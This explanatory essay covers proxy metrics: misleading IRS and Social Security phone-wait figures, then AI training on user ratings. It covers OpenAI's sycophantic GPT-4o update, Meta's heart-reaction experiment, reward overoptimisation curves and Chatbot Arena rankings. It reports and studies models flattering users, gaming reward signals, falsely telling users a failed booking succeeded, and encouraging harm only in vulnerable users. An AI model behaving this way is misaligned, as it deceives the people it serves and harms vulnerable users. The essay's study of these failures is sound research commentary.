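The Accounts Management department runs the main IRS helplines. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel's *Revise the IRS Level of Service Metrics on Telephone Lines* explains that the formula leaves out calls to any other IRS number, calls that end before the caller joins a queue, and calls resolved by automation.

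For the 2024 filing season, the IRS reported a Level of Service of 88% and an average wait of three minutes. Both figures covered only 33 telephone lines, according to WICPA's *IRS should be more transparent with phone service metrics* (2025). The wait on the other lines averaged 17 to 19 minutes, according to a Treasury audit cited by CPA Practice Advisor (2025).

Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, called the measure "arbitrary" and "misleading" in a report to Congress in June 2024, as Shaw described in *IRS Should Replace Misleading Level of Service Metric, NTA Says*. Her figures for the same season allow a comparison:

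| 2024 filing season | Share answered by an employee |
|---|---|
| Calls routed to employees, Accounts Management lines (the reported figure) | 88% |
| Calls routed to employees, other lines | 36% |
| Calls routed to employees, all lines | 63% |
| All calls received | 31% |

The IRS received 39.9 million calls that season, and its employees answered 12.4 million of them, or 31%. The reported rate of 88% is based on only 10.3 million calls. Including the other phone lines lowers it to 63%. The remaining drop to 31% comes from roughly 20 million calls that never reached an employee's queue because the caller hung up first or went to an automated response.

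Many callers to the other lines had pressing problems. About 3.7 million taxpayers rang the line for arranging to pay a tax debt, where employees answered 42% of calls after an average wait of 23 minutes. Another 3 million rang because an IRS filter had suspended their tax returns, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog that summarised Collins's report.

The 31% understates how many callers got help, though, because some get what they need from a recording. The Taxpayer Advocate Service concedes this in a similar comparison, where the IRS reported 80% and employees answered 32% of calls. The 31% is also a share of calls rather than callers, so somebody who gives up twice and gets through on the third attempt appears as three calls with one answer. The 63% is probably the fairest of these figures for a taxpayer who wants to know the chance of reaching a person after asking for one.

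None of the percentages measures whether the answer was right or solved the problem. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has recommended measuring first call resolution, the share of calls that settle the matter without a referral or another call. It describes this as the single biggest indicator of customer satisfaction.

The formula's omissions are long-standing. Collins also claims that the measure leads to "inappropriate priorities and a misallocation of resources". The IRS had a goal of 85% for these lines, which gave it a reason to staff them at the expense of the rest. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect the Taxpayer Experience* (2025) called on the IRS to publish wait times for all lines over the whole year. The IRS refused, arguing that the Level of Service doesn't provide the information needed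 to judge a taxpayer's experience and that wait times from other lines would confuse the public. The first point is right, but it is also the critics' main objection to using the measure as a benchmark. After an earlier audit, IRS managers had agreed to the Inspector General's recommendations to include every line or disclose that some were left out.

### Social Security's average speed of answer

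The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays American retirement and disability benefits. In 2025, its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, reported that waiting times on the national helpline had fallen sharply. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff waited far longer when they called, and Warren and Bisignano agreed to an independent audit. The resulting report, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025.

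The agency's main measure was the average speed of answer, the average time callers actively wait on hold for an employee. When the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. If the caller accepts the first offer, the wait counts as zero in the average, however long the callback takes. That year, employees handled 23.8 million calls through callbacks and 9.3 million from people who stayed on hold, so most of the calls in the average could count as zero.

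The inspector general also published the two waits separately. The last row of this table estimates the average over both groups:

| | January 2025 | September 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 min | 7 min | 76% |
| Wait of callers who stayed on hold | 100 min | 19 min | 81% |
| Wait for a callback | 152 min | 62 min | 59% |
| Estimated wait for all who reached an employee | 137 min | 46 min | 66% |

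In September, the reported average wait was 7 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited an average of 19. This implies that about 37% of callers stayed on hold and that the 63% who took callbacks were counted as waiting zero minutes. Using the callback group's actual wait of 62 minutes raises the overall average to 46. The estimate is slightly rough because some people hold for a while before accepting a callback.

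Common Dreams' *'Now We Know Why Trump Fired the Inspector General at Social Security'* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that a draft of the audit had included a "total wait time" of 46 minutes to over two hours, and that this figure disappeared after the agency reviewed the draft. Readers of the final report could still calculate nearly the same range from the published numbers, though few would have tried.

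The service did improve, since every wait in the table fell by more than half. But the real wait was about 4.6 times the reported one in January and 6.6 times in September, so the metric exaggerated the improvement. The reported wait can fall even when service doesn't improve. If people on hold wait 100 minutes and 70% of callers accept a callback, the reported average is 30 minutes. If 80% accept, it is 20 minutes, even if nobody reaches an employee sooner.

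About 25 million calls ended without service, and the time those callers spent waiting isn't in any of these averages. Some callers hung up, some got a message that the lines were busy, and some missed their callback. The agency also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

The inspector general nevertheless found the agency's published metrics accurate, because auditors got the same figures when they recalculated them from the telephone system's data using the agency's own definitions. In its reply, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the Social Security Administration presented this as vindication and described the fall from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "the average wait time". Recalculating a proxy metric can catch false records like those found in English ambulance services, but it can't establish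 that the metric measures what the public thinks it does.

The Social Security Administration published both hold and callback waits in March 2025 but had removed them from its website by July. Bisignano told lawmakers that he changed the metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). In June 2026, he testified that the average wait had dropped below five minutes in May (The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*). At a hearing, Representative Judy Chu asked him whether the figures included people who chose callbacks, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*.

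### Calls that automation handles

The helpline also has an automated voice agent that answers 74 common questions. Calls that it handles stay out of the average speed of answer, because the clock starts only when a caller asks for an employee. They do enter another headline number, the total of callers served, which rose 65% to 68 million in fiscal 2025. Later figures from the Social Security Administration compare the same seven months, October to April, in three fiscal years:

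| October to April | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers served by employees | 16.3m | 17.5m | 22.9m |
| Callers served by automation | 6.7m | 24.7m | 13.2m |
| Total callers served | 23.0m | 42.2m | 36.0m |
| Answer rate | 55% | 48% | 75% |

Automation accounted for 94% of the increase in callers served between the 2024 and 2025 periods. In the 2026 period, total callers served fell by 6 million, but employees served 5.4 million more. A manager who judged the helpline by callers served would rank the 2025 period best, although it had the lowest answer rate of the three.

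The 2025 total may include some calls more than once. Until April of that year, the agency counted each response from the automated system as a call, so a caller who asked about a lost card and then about office locations was counted twice. By its figures, automated calls averaged 3.5 million a month before the change and 2 million after it. The helpline also received fewer calls in the later months, but only by about a sixth.

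Little is known about whether automation solved these callers' problems. The agency offers a survey after calls with employees, and 87% of respondents say their issue was resolved on first contact. People who deal only with the automated system can't take that survey and would have to find a feedback form on the website.

More callers reached employees in 2026, but answering calls took staff away from field office work. From July 2025, the agency assigned about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national helpline, and on those days they did no field office work. The inspector general didn't audit the effect on the offices. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the staff cuts, argues in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that claims and appointments suffered.

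The agency reports that visitors to field offices waited 20.8 minutes on average in the 2026 period, down from 23.4 the year before. But field office employees served 3.6 million fewer callers by phone, which offsets two thirds of the national helpline's gain. Field offices also received fewer calls, so lower demand may explain some of that decline.

### A bot that ends calls early

Suppose 1,000 people call a benefits office in a day, each with a problem that an employee could solve. The staff can answer 600 calls, so 600 people get help and 400 give up. The example leaves out repeat calls because the staff would still be busy.

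The office then installs a bot that takes every call first. It ends 60% of calls after reading out general information, which solves the problem for one in ten of those callers, and passes the other 40% to employees. In the first round, the bot ends 600 calls and helps 60 people, and employees help 400. Of the 540 people left without a solution, 300 call again. The bot ends 180 of these repeat calls and helps 18 people, and employees help the other 120.

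| | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Calls routed to employees | 1,000 | 520 |
| Calls answered by employees | 600 | 520 |
| Share of routed calls answered | 60% | 100% |
| Calls answered by employees or the bot | 600 | 1,300 |
| People whose problem was solved | 600 | 598 |

The share of calls answered under the IRS's formula rises from 60% to 100% because the bot keeps most callers out of the denominator. The number of answered calls more than doubles, and 300 of them are from people calling back about a problem the bot didn't solve. If callers were surveyed only after conversations with employees, all of them would report getting help.

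The bot saves some work, since employees take 80 fewer calls for almost the same number of solved problems. But a manager who saw 1,300 answered calls and 80 idle slots might cut staff to the number needed for 520 calls, leaving nobody to answer if more of the remaining 402 people called back. Companies that sell chatbots often advertise the share of calls that never reach an employee, 60% here, as a containment rate. To find out how many people the bot helped, the office would have to link calls from the same person and check whether the problem was solved.

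## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and experiments that train on user ratings

Training an AI assistant on its users' ratings can raise those ratings without making the assistant more helpful. OpenAI used user ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

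### How OpenAI came to release the update

Much of what is public about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it to imitate examples of ideal answers. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals reflect, for example, an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model.

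The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own before OpenAI combined them.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", felt that this one was slightly off. According to the post-mortem, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but its release process had no test for it.

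OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers. It trusted the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about a day.

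### What OpenAI knows about the cause and what it believes

OpenAI can confirm the sequence of events, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to produce sycophancy. It believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

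The account is plausible, and an invented example shows how it could work. Suppose a flattering answer loses 2 points on the primary signal, and two changes to the training each give back 1.2 points for flattery. With either change alone, flattery still loses 0.8 points and training discourages it, but with both it gains 0.4 points and training encourages it. A company that tested the changes one at a time would therefore miss the problem.

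To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the update trained with and without the thumbs signal. The post-mortem reports no such comparison and gives no figures for the A/B test.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and one known as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

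So HH did well on both an activity count and measures of users' approval. If flattery raises both, they aren't independent checks, though managers might reasonably take their agreement as confirmation.

According to the investigation, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem during testing, unless the discussion stayed outside the formal tests.

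The investigation is more definite than OpenAI about the cause. It reports that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. However, OpenAI had gone back to GG, a version from late March, and GG was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The thumbs signal added in April can't explain the sycophancy of a model released in March. Thumbs ratings in general might, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement issued days before the post-mortem, describes them as a routine part of training.

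Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may well have been useful to OpenAI before it trained on them, since, as the company points out, a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. If training on the ratings then led ChatGPT to win approval through flattery, the ratings drifted from the quality of its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far they drifted, because the company published no measure of answer quality alongside the ratings.

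### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These rules would have given the testers who were uneasy about the April update, known internally as HH, a better chance of stopping it, though someone must still decide how much unease justifies blocking a launch.

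In its earlier statement, OpenAI instead emphasized that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps when users later find out that the advice was bad, but it helps less when they never find out or keep enjoying the flattery.

In August 2025, OpenAI published figures on sycophancy in the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5, so the score was itself a training target. The sample from live conversations is a useful check on that score, but it would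 miss the same kinds of sycophancy if the same kind of grader produced both.

That month, OpenAI also published a post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, saying it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It said it still tracked whether they returned, because returning showed that the product was useful. HH is a counterexample because people returned to it more, yet OpenAI withdrew it.

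The pressure to raise use continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that an internal memo in October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. They also describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use harms anyone, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but it gives little support for treating daily use as a sign of benefit.

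### Meta's live test with love reactions

Meta ran a comparison close to the one missing from OpenAI's account, but with a different signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "love reactions", the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict hearts, then checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn them. The model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

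They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
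| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and leave many hearts.

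People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages with a farewell had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Training on hearts therefore made "bye" more common. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish.

The farewells were the most visible side effect, but they explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If an answer with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Filtering out unnecessary goodbyes would therefore leave most of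 the training's effect in place.

The helpfulness score, used here to judge whether the answers became worse, comes from a separate reward model trained on the preferences of expert annotators. A 16% lower score doesn't mean 16% fewer solved problems. But the decline is still informative, because the researchers found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. A company that knew only this correlation would expect training for hearts to raise helpfulness, but the score fell further as the weight on hearts grew.

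Han and colleagues attribute the loss to a limited training budget, since optimizing for hearts leaves less of it for helpfulness. The model may also have learned to exploit the signal, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the paper's claim of up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is hard to reconcile with its own results. The aggressive version produced the 28%, and the researchers themselves preferred the moderate one.

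They had chosen hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. This checks one proxy against another. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the aggressive version would improve the odds by only about 0.02%, because it raised the share of answers with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%.

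The heart predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals lower. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### The curve in Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Meta compared two strengths of optimisation with a baseline. Gao and colleagues had earlier traced the rise and fall of the true score over a much wider range of strengths. As a stand-in for the true score, they used a reference reward from a model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The proxies were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 comparisons.

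The experiments measured optimisation by how far the assistant's answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. In the formulas, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the reference reward, counted from zero at the start.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the assistant itself. The two methods gave slightly different curves:

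$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain from optimising, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. For best-of-n, the reference reward peaks at a distance of α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

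The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work through an example. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 are invented for illustration:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 60,000 gives a worse result than picking it from 10, even though the winner's proxy score is higher. A company that sees only the proxy scores can't tell that its results have started getting worse.

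For best-of-n, the researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000, which is much stronger support than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and so did better under heavy optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A common safeguard, penalising the assistant for moving away from the original model, worked like stopping the optimisation early and gave no better reference reward at a given distance from that model.

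The same pattern has appeared in later experiments with newer methods that train an assistant directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. A correction against long answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

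The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one, and proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality among answers. The K term describes the rise in proportion to *d* that Gao and colleagues saw early in their curves. The other term arises because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Anyone choosing with this data can at best pick the highest-quality answer it covers, and the expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

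Adding data therefore raises the ceiling slowly, by only 38% when the number of relevant comparisons, pM, goes from 1,000 to a million. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow roughly with log(pM), because raising it further risks over-optimising. They tested the rule with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula describes a gain that levels off, so it gives an upper limit on what optimisation can achieve but doesn't predict how far the reward falls afterwards.

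Their analysis assumes that labels are either correct or wrong at random, with mistakes most likely when two answers are nearly equal. But users who like flattery make the same mistake repeatedly, so more ratings from them would only make the reward model match their taste more precisely. Like the first study, the two later ones used a language model as the reference, so they leave out the errors of human raters.

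### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied errors in the ratings themselves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. According to *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a LessWrong summary of the work, the simulated user rated each answer on a ten-point scale. The researchers labelled especially good conversations thumbs up and especially bad ones thumbs down, trained the assistant on them and repeated the process.

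In one of the four settings, which closely resembles the refund desk, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it often said the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, to play down the risks of harmful actions, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

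The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

This would barely change average ratings. If the satisfaction rate among that 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, and an A/B test would show a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with such users and have a 13% chance of finding none.

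Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem, as the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. In the booking setting, using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. For a company in OpenAI's position, adding a general sycophancy test to the release process may therefore not be enough. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like the ones in training, because that is where the behaviour appears.

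The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the vulnerable users. They gave most of these users a description implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect persisted without one. The researchers call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. They repeated the main result with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. The experiments establish that training can teach a model to single out and exploit a minority of users if that minority rewards bad behaviour, but not how many real users do so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That is evidence that there are many vulnerable users, but not that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings targeted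 them.

### Human evaluators and a disputed result

Williams and colleagues supported their simulations by citing a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on a reward model of people's preferences. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer. They gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program and let them run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

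The two sets of question-answering results come from different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because that resembled how the students checked the code.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
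|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' work as before, or slightly more, so they were not putting in less effort.

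In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original results would directly demonstrate drift only if the training was sound.

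Carroll, one of the critics, also co-led the simulated-user study, which had relied on the result they criticise. In their LessWrong post, the critics say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so Wen's figures are still evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The figures no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, or produces it at a similar size, though a single corrected experiment can't rule that out. The correction does leave the simulated-user study without its main support from real people. The ChatGPT update and Meta's test both involved many real users, but neither compared those users' ratings with answers known to be right or wrong.

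## Public leaderboards built from users' votes

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. This is a simpler judgement than deciding whether to press thumbs up, where the user compares a single answer with whatever standard she has in mind. LMSYS, a research group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. The project later became a company called LMArena, now named Arena. Developers quote its rankings when they launch models, so they have a strong reason to win votes.

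### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating competitors on the results of paired contests, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that Arena publishes, the formula is:

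$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall leaderboard with 1527 points and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was thirtieth with 1482, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). For a 45-point lead, the rating formula gives the leader an expected 1/(1 + 10^(−45/400)), or about 56%, of the votes that pick a winner between the two. The model in thirtieth place should therefore get about 44 of every 100 such votes. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

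The formula also gives an expected result for two models that users have never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it in 76% of votes.

Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted vote between any two models unchanged. A rating of 1500 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy or usefulness, and a model can rank first while failing at much of what people ask of it.

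Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating. After 4,262 votes, Gemini 4 Carbon's margin was 10 points either way, which was too wide to separate it from the second-placed model, 7 points behind. More votes narrow the margin but don't remove a bias that voters share.

### What a vote registers

Voters choose their own questions, so a model's overall rating depends on the mix of topics they ask about. Chiang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python, a lead of nearly 600 points on Arena's scale, but only 53% on film recommendations, a lead of about 20. These figures are rough because each topic had only 30 questions, but the difference between topics is clear. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those a company's customers ask.

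Users can vote without checking the facts. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues took 160 past contests between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. They had graduate students fact-check the answers with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each contest. The students didn't know which model had written each answer.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against | Arena voters | First expert | Second expert |
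|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters preferred the same model as the experts did, but by a smaller margin. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between ratings without changing the order, but the order can change if mistakes favour particular models, such as those that write wrong answers persuasively.

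Voters and experts agreed on 73% to 83% of individual contests, which Chiang and colleagues consider high. But some of that agreement is expected by chance, because everyone favoured GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. Ignoring ties, two raters with these win rates who chose independently would agree on 67% to 75% of contests. In one of the four comparisons between voters and an expert, the actual agreement was no higher than chance. Agreement between the two experts was also sometimes close to chance, at 79% for the GPT-3.5 contests when chance would give about 76%. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer an expert would choose, and the ranking relies on thousands of votes to average out the errors.

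Other research suggests that some errors are systematic. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical errors.

Comparisons have an advantage over thumbs, because a voter can rank two answers without deciding how good an answer has to be. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that had not changed during that time. Arena's voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. For the same pair of models, the share who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters judged often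 in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Voters became stricter as the models improved, an effect called scale shift. Individual voters raised their standards over time, and later arrivals were stricter than early ones. The average model of August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023, an improvement of about 220 rating points. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. A company that tracked only this share would have concluded that models had not improved. The vote records don't include the text of the questions, so the researchers had to rely on labels for topic, language and difficulty to rule out harder questions as the cause.

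A stable ranking can still be a poor guide to how accurate the assistants are, because voters who always prefer the more attractive answer would also produce a stable ranking.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024, Arena's operators tried to separate what models said from how they presented it. Their method, style control, adds four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the details. In simplified form:

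$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The β terms are the models' strengths after the adjustment. Each z measures how far A exceeds B on one feature, and its γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a 20-word difference counts more between short answers than between long ones. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale to make their effects comparable.

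Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer relative to its rival gains the equivalent of 43 points. That is nearly the gap between first and thirtieth place in November 2026.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. Hard prompts are a subset of more demanding questions:

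| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

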